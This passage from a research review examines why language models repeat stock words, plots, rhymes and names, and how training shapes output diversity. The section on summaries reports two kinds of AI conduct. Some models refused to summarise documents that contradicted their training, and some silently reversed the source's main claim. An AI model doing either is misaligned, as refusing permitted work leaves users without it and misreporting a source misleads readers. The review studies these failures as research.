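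The explanation seems to be that the ban has a large effect on some prompts and very little on others. Among prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 90 percentage points when the model's most probable answer complied, and by 19 points when it didn't. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, since the model can only fail if the word is still probable. Even so, the gap is hard to explain if the instruction has the same weight every time.

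Twenty-seven per cent of the failures happened instead because naming the forbidden word made the model more likely to use it. This was typical of failures at low pressure, where the ban raised the word's probability by an average of 41 points. The word was not the model's default in these cases, so the model was probably repeating it from the prompt. A researcher who counted only violations would mistake these failures for a pull toward typical text.

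Rana also looked for the cause inside the network. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90 per cent of failures, but also in 93 per cent of successes, so this popular explanation cannot be what distinguishes failures from successes.

A more direct test is activation patching, which copies part of the network's internal state from one run into another. Rana recorded the state at the position just before the answer in a run without the ban, then inserted it into a run with the ban, one layer at a time. In the first 18 of the model's 28 layers, this had almost no effect. In later layers, the swap raised the probability of the forbidden word by up to 38 points where the model had obeyed the ban, and lowered it by up to 15 points where the model had failed to obey.

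The swap at the last layer has to reproduce the output from the run without the ban, because no layers follow it, so the informative result is that the effect first appears around layer 18 or 20. Rana chose about equal numbers of prompts from each range of pressure, so failures at low pressure, where naming the word backfires, affect the drop among failures more than they would in the full set, where 438 of the 624 failures had a pressure of at least 0.8.

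All of this evidence comes from one small model. The task is also unusually harsh, because the model must answer in a single word and can't use the best one. If it can't say "Paris", it has to give a worse answer or break the one-word rule. A model writing a story can usually rephrase a sentence to avoid a word, so violations may be rarer there, although a long text has many more places to slip. Rana recommends describing what to avoid without naming it, but did not test this.

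### Summaries that change what the source says

A summary should report what a document says, whether or not the document is correct. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (*Emergent Unfaithfulness*, 2026) studied what happens when a document's main claim conflicts with a model's training. They wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of research reports. The documents in each pair differed only in the main claim, which matched what models generally treat as true in one version and contradicted it in the other.

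A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The main measure is a simple difference:

gap = faithful summaries of agreeing documents − faithful summaries of conflicting documents

Every model had a gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest; it was faithful to about 99 per cent of the agreeing documents and 67 per cent of the conflicting ones. Larger models tended to have larger gaps. In the Llama 3.1 family, the gap was 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 26.1 at 70 billion. Asking the 70-billion-parameter model to reason first increased its gap to 40.7 points.

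The most worrying failure is a summary that states the opposite of the source without telling the reader. Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, did this for 6.2 per cent of the conflicting documents on safety-related topics after instruction tuning, and for 46.9 per cent after preference training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for only 1.3 per cent of these documents. It refused to summarize 46.6 per cent of them, which at least lets the user know something is wrong.

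A reversed claim is an error toward what the model would otherwise say about the topic, so these failures pass the test for direction. Documents on subjective questions support this interpretation, because models are less likely to have a firm position on those questions and the gap there was close to zero. But a typical summary repeats what its source says, so a model that reverses the claim is departing from the usual form of a summary. Familiar facts and trained caution can override a request even when the request follows the conventions of the genre.

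Safety training seems to be only part of the cause. When Zahraei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model without safety data, faithfulness on safety-related topics improved by 7.5 points after preference training. The overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, partly because the model became slightly less faithful to documents with wrong facts or mathematics.

The style of the documents also affects the kind of failure. In a separate test on 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models gave unfaithful summaries 37 to 46 per cent of the time when not asked to reason. Most of these summaries weakened the post's claim, for example by turning a confident statement into something the author "claims", and almost none reversed it.

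Changing the preference data helped more than removing the safety data. Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the training pairs so that the better answer was always the faithful summary, which cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Users can't retrain a model, but they can ask it to stick to the source. This raised faithfulness by a median of 8.8 points across 15 models, but lowered it for five. One of the five, Gemma 3 12B, had often reported the claim accurately and added a separate disclaimer. It was now told not to add any opinion or knowledge of its own, which ruled out the disclaimers, and its faithfulness on sensitive social topics fell by 26 points.

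## Standard plots and phrases in generated stories and poems

A user who asks for a poem about the sea specifies only the form and the subject. If the model mentions moonlight every time, that is a default, since it doesn't override anything the user asked for. Researchers have measured the defaults of generated stories and poems in detail, but have rarely tested whether an explicit request changes them.

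### Stock words in a million poems

In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected about 1.13 million English poems from 16 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They paired 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had 19 models each write a prompt for every pair, so that the results would not depend on one wording.

The similarity of two poems is the number of content words they share divided by the number of different content words in the two together. For example, one model's haiku about prison reads "Cold stone walls confine / Years stretch thin in silent cells / Hope whispers softly". Another model wrote "Cold steel walls confine / Shadows dance upon the floor / Freedom's distant dream". Apart from "in", "upon" and "the", the poems contain 19 different words and share three ("cold", "walls" and "confine"), so their similarity is 3 ÷ 19, or 0.16.

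The main results compare poems that the same model wrote in the same form and on the same subject. Haiku had the highest average similarity, 0.159, and couplets the lowest, 0.082. The subject explains some of this similarity, since two poems about prison will share some words. But poems in the same form were more alike than poems by the same model on the same subject in different forms, so each form also seems to have some stock vocabulary.

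Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 per cent of its poems. Other common words and phrases were particular to one family of models. "Plea" appeared in 26 to 53 per cent of poems by Google's Gemma 3 models, depending on their size, and in no more than 2 per cent of any other model's. Mistral's Ministral models began 16.8 per cent of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

The models also used many rhyming words only rarely. Even the least varied model rhymed almost 3,800 different words, but the most common 1 per cent of rhyming pairs made up 31 to 50 per cent of all rhymes, depending on the model. A sharpened distribution would produce this pattern.

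In a collection of human poems, the most common 1 per cent of rhyming pairs accounted for only 12 per cent of rhymes. That collection has just 1,442 poems, all by published poets, and Matthews and Hamilton did not match them to the generated poems by form or subject. Some of the gap probably comes from the difference in size between the collections, because a larger collection contains more rare rhymes, so its top 1 per cent includes more pairs and covers more of the total.

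Matthews and Hamilton conclude that models come close to human variety when a prompt is especially rare or unusual, and they advise users to make specific requests. Their conclusion is plausible, but they did not measure how rare each prompt was or compare rare prompts with common ones.

### The same plot in 236 countries

In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) looked for default plots. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for 50 stories for each of 236 countries, using prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". They included "potential" because without it the model had often summarized existing novels.

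Norwegian stories had fjords and heroines called Freya or Astrid, and Palestinian stories had olive trees, but the plot was nearly always the same whatever the country. The protagonist lives in a small community, or returns to one, and finds that it is losing touch with its past. She organizes a festival or something similar, and the community revives. In the Norwegian version, a forest spirit usually warns her of the problem first. Rettberg and Wigers point out that in the best-known Norwegian folktales, the hero instead leaves home, wins a princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of returning.

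The model also repeated titles. It called 20 of its 50 Norwegian stories "The Whispering Pines" and began 23 of its 50 American titles with "The Last Train".

In these stories, the model filled in details that the prompt left open. A "Norwegian story" can mean a story set in Norway or one with a Norwegian kind of plot, and the prompt didn't rule out festivals. Rettberg and Wigers identified the shared plot by reading the stories for four nationalities closely and sampling those for many others, so they give no count of how many of the 11,800 stories follow it. They used only one model and one prompt, and they leave open whether the prompt caused some of the similarity.

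Larger models also repeat themselves. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), named after a recurring lighthouse keeper, found that 88.3 per cent of 20,000 stories by four models contained at least one of 11 words.

### Plot steps and character types

Plots are easier to compare when they are broken into labelled steps. In 1928, the folklorist Vladimir Propp listed such steps for Russian folktales. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adapts his list into 34 steps for Chinese web novels, including a struggle with an enemy, a gain in power and a loss of memory.

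Three models each continued the same story opening five times. All five continuations by Doubao, a ByteDance model, followed the same seven steps, except that the fourth varied. The scene is set, a misfortune comes to light, and the hero learns something. He then either loses his memory or fights an enemy. After that, a helper appears, the hero responds, and he gains a new power. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B each produced five different sequences, although all of DeepSeek-R1's included a victory or a defeat.

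Fifteen continuations are a small sample, and Ma and colleagues had no human continuations of the same opening for comparison. In the published novels they analysed, human authors also followed the usual pattern for each common type of plot, such as a battle or an adventure, at least 60 per cent of the time. A model that writes battles in the standard way has therefore learned a real convention of the genre.

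Ma and colleagues attribute the repetition to models not understanding what the steps mean, because even the best models labelled only 36 per cent of the steps correctly in two short passages. Their conclusion doesn't follow, since a writer can vary a plot without being able to label its parts.

In *CASPER in the Machine*, Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied protagonists in four genres. They took 200 human-written stories from an internet forum and had a language model write a prompt that could have led to each one. Eight models with up to about 70 billion parameters then wrote 4,400 stories from these prompts. One of them, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, also classified each protagonist on eight pairs of traits, such as complex or simple.

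The clearest difference was in the endings. Most of the human stories left questions about the protagonist open, while most of the generated ones settled them. The instruction to write a "complete short story" may have contributed to this.

The defaults also varied by genre. Generated protagonists were rarely exaggerated types in domestic stories but often were in science fiction and fantasy. Only 59 per cent of the science fiction and fantasy protagonists had a settled ending. In thrillers, almost all the protagonists' thoughts and motives were clear to the reader, although the genre often depends on secrets.

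Generated stories tended to have a settled ending, but only 3 per cent of the prompts gave the same result on this trait in every run. The classifications are also imperfect, since even the human experts who labelled a test set agreed only moderately. The paper gives conflicting results on whether generated protagonists are more exaggerated overall than those in human-written stories.

*Spoiler Alert* (2026) instead measures how well a model can predict a story's ending from what comes before. By this measure, stories from leading models had less tension than any other collection in the study, although automated judges rated them above professional fiction.

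### Poems that should not rhyme

Rhyme provides the clearest evidence that the pull toward typical text can override instructions in creative writing. Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024) found in *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favored rhymed four-line stanzas and sometimes used them even when the prompt called for another style.

Heuser (2025), in *Cultural Collapse*, measured how often nine models used rhyme in about 15,000 poems. Some prompts asked for rhyme, some asked for unrhymed verse, and some specified neither. Software counted a poem as rhymed if at least 40% of its lines rhymed.

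| Poems | Share that rhymed |
|---|---|
| Human poets before the late nineteenth century | 84–91% |
| Human poets since the Second World War | 4% |
| Models, no instruction about rhyme | 95% |
| Models, prompts for unrhymed verse | 53% |
| – Gemini Pro | 88% |
| – OLMo 2 | 83% |
| – Claude models | 50% |
| – ChatGPT models | 36% |
| – DeepSeek | 31% |
| – Llama 3.1 | 25% |

The prompts for unrhymed verse raised the odds of an unrhymed poem from 1:19 to almost even, which corresponds to a weight of about 17 in the odds model. This figure is rough because it averages over models that behaved very differently.

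Only five of the eight prompts for unrhymed verse said directly that the poem should not rhyme. The other three asked for free verse, blank verse or the style of Walt Whitman, so a rhymed response to them did not override a plain instruction. Every model outside the ChatGPT family tended to rhyme when asked for blank verse, perhaps because it had not learned the term well. But even if every poem from those three prompts rhymed, at least about 25 per cent of the poems from the five direct prompts must also have rhymed to produce the average of 53 per cent, assuming that each prompt counted equally. Detection errors are unlikely to explain this, since the same software found rhyme in only 4 per cent of the postwar human poems.

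Mentioning rhyme might itself encourage rhyming, just as naming a forbidden word sometimes encouraged its use in Rana's experiment. So Heuser ran a second test that never mentioned rhyme. The models received the first five lines of a human poem and had to finish it from memory or, failing that, imitate its style. Heuser then removed any completions that resembled the original. The models rhymed less when continuing modern poems than older ones, but still significantly more than postwar poets do.

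All nine models are old by now, and newer ones may follow the instruction more reliably. Still, these models failed to follow a simple request about half the time, defaulting instead to a form that living poets have largely abandoned.

### What replaces a forbidden name

Certain names, such as Elara and Elias, recur constantly in generated fiction. When an instruction suppresses a default like this, the model still has to choose something else. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examines what models choose instead, using 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages.

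Their measure is the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name:

chance of a match = sum of c × (c − 1) over all names ÷ (N × (N − 1))

Here c is the number of characters with a given name and N is the total number of characters. If four characters out of ten are called Elara and the other six all have different names, the chance is 12 ÷ 90, or 13 per cent.

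The table divides this chance between a model's usual names and all other names. A name counts as usual if the model gave it to at least 2 per cent of characters when it had no instruction about names. The figures are averages over 19 models.

| Method | Matches on usual names | Matches on other names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about names | 7.0% | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| Ban on the model's 20 most frequent names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
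| Software that tracks and rejects overused names | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The models mostly followed the ban, so few of these repetitions are overrides. Matches on other names became about five times as common, but total matches still fell by more than three-quarters. The names therefore became more varied overall, though some new ones recurred often. Gemma 3 27B, for example, used "Hemlock" 44 times.

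Some of this shift would happen even if a model simply skipped the banned names. Suppose it calls 40 per cent of its characters Elara, 20 per cent Elias and 10 per cent Rowan. If it drops Elara and Elias and keeps the other names in the same proportions to one another, Rowan's share rises to 25 per cent.

But the ban also led models to invent more names. In English stories, the share of names that appear in official American records fell from 52 to 20 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B had rarely named its characters. When given a list of forbidden names, it began to name them, and its names became more repetitive because it used "Zorvath" 78 times and "Zephyrine" 73 times.

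A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help. Repetition rose slightly in 13 of the 20 models, although the average change was small enough to be due to chance. This looks more like an override of the instruction, but the instruction is hard to comply with because Elara is uncommon among real people, and a model that writes each story separately has no record of how often it has already used the name.

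In the tracking method, the model writes a story with placeholders, then suggests five sets of names and estimates a probability for each. Software records the names the model has used and picks a set that avoids the overused ones. Asking for alternatives reduced repetition by 89 per cent without tracking and by 95 per cent with it. The full method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. In a small blind comparison, three readers showed no significant preference between these stories and ordinary ones.

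Stories with more varied names did not necessarily have more varied plots. The prompt's requirements seem to have mattered more for the stories as a whole. Mozo Quesada and colleagues usually required each story to include five pictured objects in order. They report that stories without this requirement were more alike, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.312, compared with 0.271 for stories with it. This gives some support to the advice to make specific requests, though the result concerns how detailed a request is, not how unusual it is.

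### Requests for an unusual plot

Experiments that ask for an unusual plot or ending and then check whether the finished story has it seem to be very rare. Such an experiment would need three versions of a prompt with the same premise, one that specifies no ending, one that requests the usual ending and one that requests an unusual ending. The first version measures the default, and the second shows how well the model follows instructions about endings when they agree with the default. Short stories would be enough, because staying consistent over a very long story is a separate problem.

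*Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) uses a similar design. It sets a target and measures how far stories deviate from it, but the target is a sequence of reader responses rather than a plot. The check with human readers covered only eight stories.

*Narrative Landscape* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested how instructions affect a model's story plans. Six models each chose 20 elements for a single story from a list of 200 covering events, style, characters and settings, and repeated this 160 times under each instruction. GPT-5 was the most consistent. Two of its plans typically shared about 9 of their 20 elements, while random choices would share about 2. An instruction that emphasized creativity lowered the overlap to about 8.

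GPT-5 was also told to plan stories as a hopeful writer or as a cynical one who exposes futility and failure. Its plans were about equally repetitive in both cases but used clearly different elements, so the instruction replaced one set of preferences with another. This is encouraging for users who want a bleak story, but the model wrote only plans and could still have given a bleak one a comforting ending in the story itself.

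An earlier study by the same group, *Style over Story* (2025), found that models tend to prefer style elements to plot elements, with GPT-4.1 showing the strongest preference. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to choose the elements easiest to carry out, it picked more events and fewer style elements than when they asked for the best story, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain why it neglected plot. A user who asks only for an "unusual" story may get unusual prose with an ordinary plot.

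Requests for unpleasant characters give more direct evidence of failure. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) describes results from MoralRolePlay, a benchmark in which models play characters ranging from good to evil. The models played kind characters well but consistently failed with morally ambiguous ones, replacing subtle malice with crude aggression and deceit with open moralizing. A pull toward the benevolent characters that models play best could explain the moralizing but not the aggression, since a crudely aggressive character can still be a villain. The aggression looks more like a simplified version of what the prompt requested.

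## Whether defaults come from pretraining or from later training

Defaults such as Elias the lighthouse keeper could come from the pretraining text, from post-training, or from both. Post-training could strengthen preferences that the base model already had, and the mathematics of preference training shows how.

### The prior survives preference training

In the standard form of preference training, a reward r(x, y) measures how much people like answer y to prompt x. Training looks for the model π that maximizes

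average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the one that training starts from. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β)

The reference model's probability therefore remains a factor in the trained model's probability. If two answers earn the same reward, the trained model gives them the same relative probabilities as before. If one answer was 199 times as probable as another, the less probable one needs a reward advantage of about 5.3 × β to become equally probable, because the natural logarithm of 199 is about 5.3. As in the odds model, the reward adds to the log-odds.

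The formula describes the ideal result of training, which a real run only approaches. It also doesn't cover instruction tuning, which has no reward.

### When raters prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the people who rate answers tend to favor familiar text, partly because it is easier to process. They call this typicality bias, and they add it to the reward:

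r(x, y) = true quality + α × log π_ref(y | x)

The number α measures the strength of the bias. (The original also has a noise term.) Putting this reward into the solution above gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(true quality ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

Any positive bias raises the prior to a power above one. Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

Suppose three equally good jokes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their total, 0.160, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The bias, α, doesn't have to be large, because γ depends on its size relative to β. An α of 0.2 and a β of 0.1 would be enough.

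Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of answers from a set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to be rated more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model.

This is good evidence that raters prefer more probable text, but equally correct answers can differ in quality, and a clearly written answer might be both more probable and more helpful. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

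Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether post-training gives models a similar preference for predictable text. They studied the 7-billion-parameter models in two families, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, at each stage of training. Models from each stage wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

Post-training made the writing more predictable. Surprisal per token, measured with a base model from the other family, was 7 to 9 per cent lower for OLMo 2's post-trained stories and 24 to 25 per cent lower for Zephyr's. Almost all of this change came during instruction tuning, and preference training slightly reversed it.

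When asked which story was better, the trained judges did not clearly favor the more predictable one any more than their base models had. The data are consistent with an increase of at most about 5 percentage points, even on the pairs that differed most. This result doesn't support the idea that preference training teaches models a general preference for predictable stories. It also doesn't rule out a bias among human raters, since a model can learn to write in a certain way without learning to prefer such writing as a judge.

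### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no further training. The user asks the model for several answers, usually five, and a probability for each. The user can also ask for unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 0.10.

"Verbalized Sampling: How to Mitigate Mode Collapse and Unlock LLM Diversity" argues that the most probable reply to a request for one joke is the stock joke, while the most probable reply to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied set that resembles what the model learned in pretraining. When asked for a distribution of US states, Claude Sonnet 4 gave probabilities close to the states' frequencies in a large sample of pretraining text. Ordinary requests kept producing California and Texas.

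Verbalized sampling produced poems, stories and jokes that were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from ordinary prompts. When the task was to write a story beginning "Without a goodbye", all three published examples from an ordinary prompt continue with the disappearance of a woman called Elara, whose side of the bed is cold. With verbalized sampling, one story is about a friend's farewell email, another is about the last star going out, and a third is about a DJ who collapses mid-song.

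People also rated how different pairs of outputs were, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories.

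Other tests found no consistent benefit from asking models to state probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions with many correct answers and asked for as many of them as possible. When allowed up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the possibilities with a plain request and 87 per cent when it also had to state probabilities. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92 and 94 per cent.

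Verbalized sampling can lower quality somewhat, although Zhang and colleagues found a smaller drop in larger models. Versions that added step-by-step reasoning or several turns of conversation improved quality in those models.

The method treats each request separately, which is why Mozo Quesada and colleagues combined it with software that keeps count of names.

These experiments measured variety rather than compliance with unusual instructions. Even if the model's outputs matched the base model's distribution exactly, a user who wanted an unusual ending would still have to ask for it. If 1 detective story in 200 leaves the culprit unrevealed, a set of five will include such a story only about 2.5 per cent of the time.

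### Similar answers before preference training

In Zhang and colleagues' own measurements of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, about 70 per cent of the loss of diversity in its poems happened before the model saw any preference data. On their scale, diversity was 45.4 per cent in the base model, 20.8 after instruction tuning and 10.8 after preference training. If typicality bias were the main cause of sameness, most of the loss should have come with preference training. With verbalized sampling, diversity stayed at around 30 per cent through the later stages.

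Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, go further and argue that the sameness is latent in base models. They first compared stages of post-training in Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, another open family. At each stage, the models gave 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, and software scored the answers' similarity in meaning, with a maximum of 1.

The 70-billion-parameter Tulu model had a similarity score of 0.73 after instruction tuning and 0.82 after preference training. Fortier and colleagues emphasize how high the first score is and call the later increase modest. But preference training removed about a third of the difference that remained after instruction tuning, and about 15 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

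The requests that produced the most uniform answers after instruction tuning were nearly the same ones that did so at the end of training. Preference training seems to have strengthened existing defaults more than it created new ones. The absolute scores are probably higher than they would be for ordinary requests, because the study used requests already known to produce similar answers.

This comparison doesn't include the base models, so it can't show whether instruction tuning created the sameness or exposed it.

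### Rivers, thieves and sandwiches

To find out, Fortier and colleagues instruction-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters themselves. They used 950 general examples and 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the metaphors were about the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope.

The model still had favorite images, such as a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia and a shadow for doubt. On average, a topic's favorite image appeared in 39 per cent of its metaphors. The 30 metaphors in the training data contained none of these images, so the preferences probably came from pretraining. However, Claude wrote those 30 metaphors, and the model might have picked up some of a chat assistant's taste from them even without seeing the same images.

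The researchers then tried to change the favorites. In separate training runs, they added one metaphor for each topic and later gave the model the same request.

| Image in the added metaphor | How often the model then used it |
|---|---|
| The model's favorite | 48–92% |
| Its sixth most common image | 1–12% |
| An implausible image involving food | It did not take hold |

One of the food metaphors began "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". After 14 passes through the training data, the model still compared time to a river. It did learn the sandwich metaphor when the data contained five to seven copies of it.

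Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can amplify a preference but cannot introduce one. The repeated sandwich contradicts the strong version of this claim, because training did introduce an image the model had never used. A better reading is that the model needs more evidence to adopt a less probable image, as the odds model predicts. Five to seven copies are also few in a set of about 1,000 examples, although they are a larger share of the metaphors.

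The most direct evidence for the latent preferences comes from base models, which had no further training. When the prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama 3.1 produced images ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers added "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87 per cent of its metaphors, and OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 per cent. The effect was weaker on some other topics. Qwen3's most common image for nostalgia, a ghost, appeared in only 16 per cent of its metaphors.

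Examples in the prompt had a similar effect. When the prompt included three familiar metaphors, 82 per cent of the new metaphors about time used a river and 17 per cent used a thief. When it included three less conventional metaphors, 27 per cent used a river, 2 per cent used a thief, and the rest were spread over 26 other images.

A base model has strong preferences for stock images, but they appear mainly when the prompt suggests a conventional answer. Post-training can also change which image a model favors. The base version of OLMo 3 favored the thief, while the published samples from its post-trained versions all use a river.

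Even a preference found in a base model need not come from human writing. Recent pretraining text can include chatbot answers, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that this may be why Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge.

### Tracing the lighthouse stories

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno looked in the training data for the source of a default. They collected 20,000 stories from four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, using requests as open as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of 11 stock words, and more than half contained a lighthouse.

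One of the models belongs to the OLMo 3 family, whose training data is public. The researchers counted the stock words in that data and in 2,700 recent English novels. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining text | Fiction in post-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
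| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The words are more common in the post-training stories than in the novels or the pretraining text, but far rarer than in the output. Of the 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053 (about 3.9 per cent) contain at least one of the 11 words. The share rises from 3.0 per cent in the instruction-tuning data to 8.0 per cent in the preference data and 10.9 per cent in the reinforcement learning data.

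This rise is consistent with later training stages strengthening an existing default, but it doesn't show that preference training caused models to write about lighthouses. Preference training uses the difference between chosen and rejected answers, and Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen ones. If the rejected stories contained just as many lighthouses, the pairs would not train the model to favor lighthouses.

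Much of the remaining post-training fiction uses copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that models learn to avoid such material, which leaves gentle stories about lighthouse keepers as a safe choice. They didn't test this, and the effect would have to be very strong, since going from 3.8 to 88.3 per cent multiplies the odds by about 190.

### Why word counts miss the default

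Fortier and colleagues trace sameness to pretraining, while Hamilton and Mimno find their stock words concentrated in post-training data. Despite this apparent disagreement, both report that simple frequency in the training text does not predict what models write. Fortier and colleagues reached this conclusion about pretraining text in a preliminary analysis of their metaphors.

Both accounts can be right if pretraining supplies the candidates and post-training helps choose among them. A word's frequency in a corpus doesn't measure how probable it is after a particular prompt. "Elias" could be rare overall but quite likely as the name of an old lighthouse keeper. If post-training makes gentle stories about such characters the usual response to "Write a story", the name will become common in responses too.

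Sharpening can also turn a small minority into a majority. Suppose 4 per cent of stories are lighthouse stories, and the other 96 per cent are divided equally among 240 other kinds. Lighthouse stories are then ten times as common as any other kind. If training cubes the probabilities, they become 1,000 times as common as any other kind, and their share rises to 1,000 ÷ 1,240, or 81 per cent.

The numbers are invented, and real lighthouse stories don't form such a neat group. Those in the OLMo data covered many topics, including fan fiction. But the example shows why a default can be uncommon in the training text as long as it is more common than each alternative.

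Other work suggests that the chat setting itself triggers the narrower behavior. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B open-ended prompts such as "Think of a food". Across 50 answers, the post-trained version concentrated on fewer topics than the base model in all eight subjects they tried.

The post-trained model also predicted its next word with far more certainty when writing as the assistant. Its median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages outside the chat format. Some of that gap is because its own text is easier for it to predict, but the assistant format lowered its entropy even on text by other models.

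Yun, An and colleagues likewise found in *The Price of Format* that the markers that structure a chat make answers more alike, even at high temperatures. The model may therefore still have the wider range it learned in pretraining, although ordinary chat requests rarely bring it out. This would help explain why verbalized sampling works.

Two experiments could separate the sources more cleanly. Researchers could retrain OLMo 3 without the 3,053 stories and count the lighthouses again. They could also give its base model an opening such as "Sure! Here is a story" and see whether Elias appears before any post-training. Hamilton and Mimno's evidence is a comparison of word counts, so it can't show what would happen in either case.

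### Where diversity is lost

Which training stage narrows the output most depends on what each stage contains. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares three 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 trained from the same base model. One reasons before it answers, one answers directly, and one was trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone. The table shows the average change in diversity of meaning over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's.

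| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Direct answers | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning version trained on about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, which probably explains its large early loss of diversity. The direct version started from the reasoning version's instruction-tuned model and trained on more varied data. This second round of instruction tuning restored a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity, so instruction tuning doesn't always make outputs more alike.

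Karouzos and colleagues also turned off reasoning in the first version, which lowered accuracy on harder tasks but did not restore diversity. They conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem on their own, which is broader than their experiment supports because they tried only one such change. Verbalized sampling, which changes the request instead, recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity in Tulu 3.

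The version that kept nearly all of the base model's variety on short stories wrote no better than the base model, according to a model judge that preferred its stories only about half the time. The two fully trained versions lost 63 per cent of that variety but won more than 97 per cent of their comparisons with the base model.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, show that further training on examples can correct diversity in either direction. They compared how often two answers from a model match with how often two people's answers do:

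ratio = chance that two model answers match ÷ chance that two human answers match

A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the people it should imitate, and a higher ratio means it repeats itself too much. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the four small chat models began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 human answers, the typical ratio for every model on every survey was within 10 per cent of 1.

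A small amount of training sometimes made results worse. Qwen3.5-2B, which started closest to the human level, rose to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

Skobelev and colleagues measured how similar computer programs were in structure instead of looking for exact matches. Two models initially wrote more varied programs than human programmers did, and two wrote less varied ones. Training on human solutions moved all four toward the human level of variety.

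Skobelev and colleagues also proved a limit on how large the mismatch can be:

|model's chance of a match − people's chance of a match| ≤ √KL

KL here measures how poorly the model's probabilities fit the human answers. If KL is 0.01, the two chances can differ by at most 0.1, so a model that learns the human distribution well enough must also learn its variety.

This makes it unlikely that instruction tuning inherently narrows output. More likely, the tuning examples lack variety or are too few. However, the experiments used survey answers and short programs, and matching the full range of human stories would take far more data.

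### More obedient and more alike

The same training that makes answers more alike also makes models follow instructions. The two effects can occur together because the base model already contains much of the connection between a request and its answer.

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt and colleagues trained models on answers alone. They also tested whether a model assigns a higher probability to the right answer to a request than to a good answer to a different request. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model did so 80 per cent of the time, and its instruction-tuned version 77 per cent.

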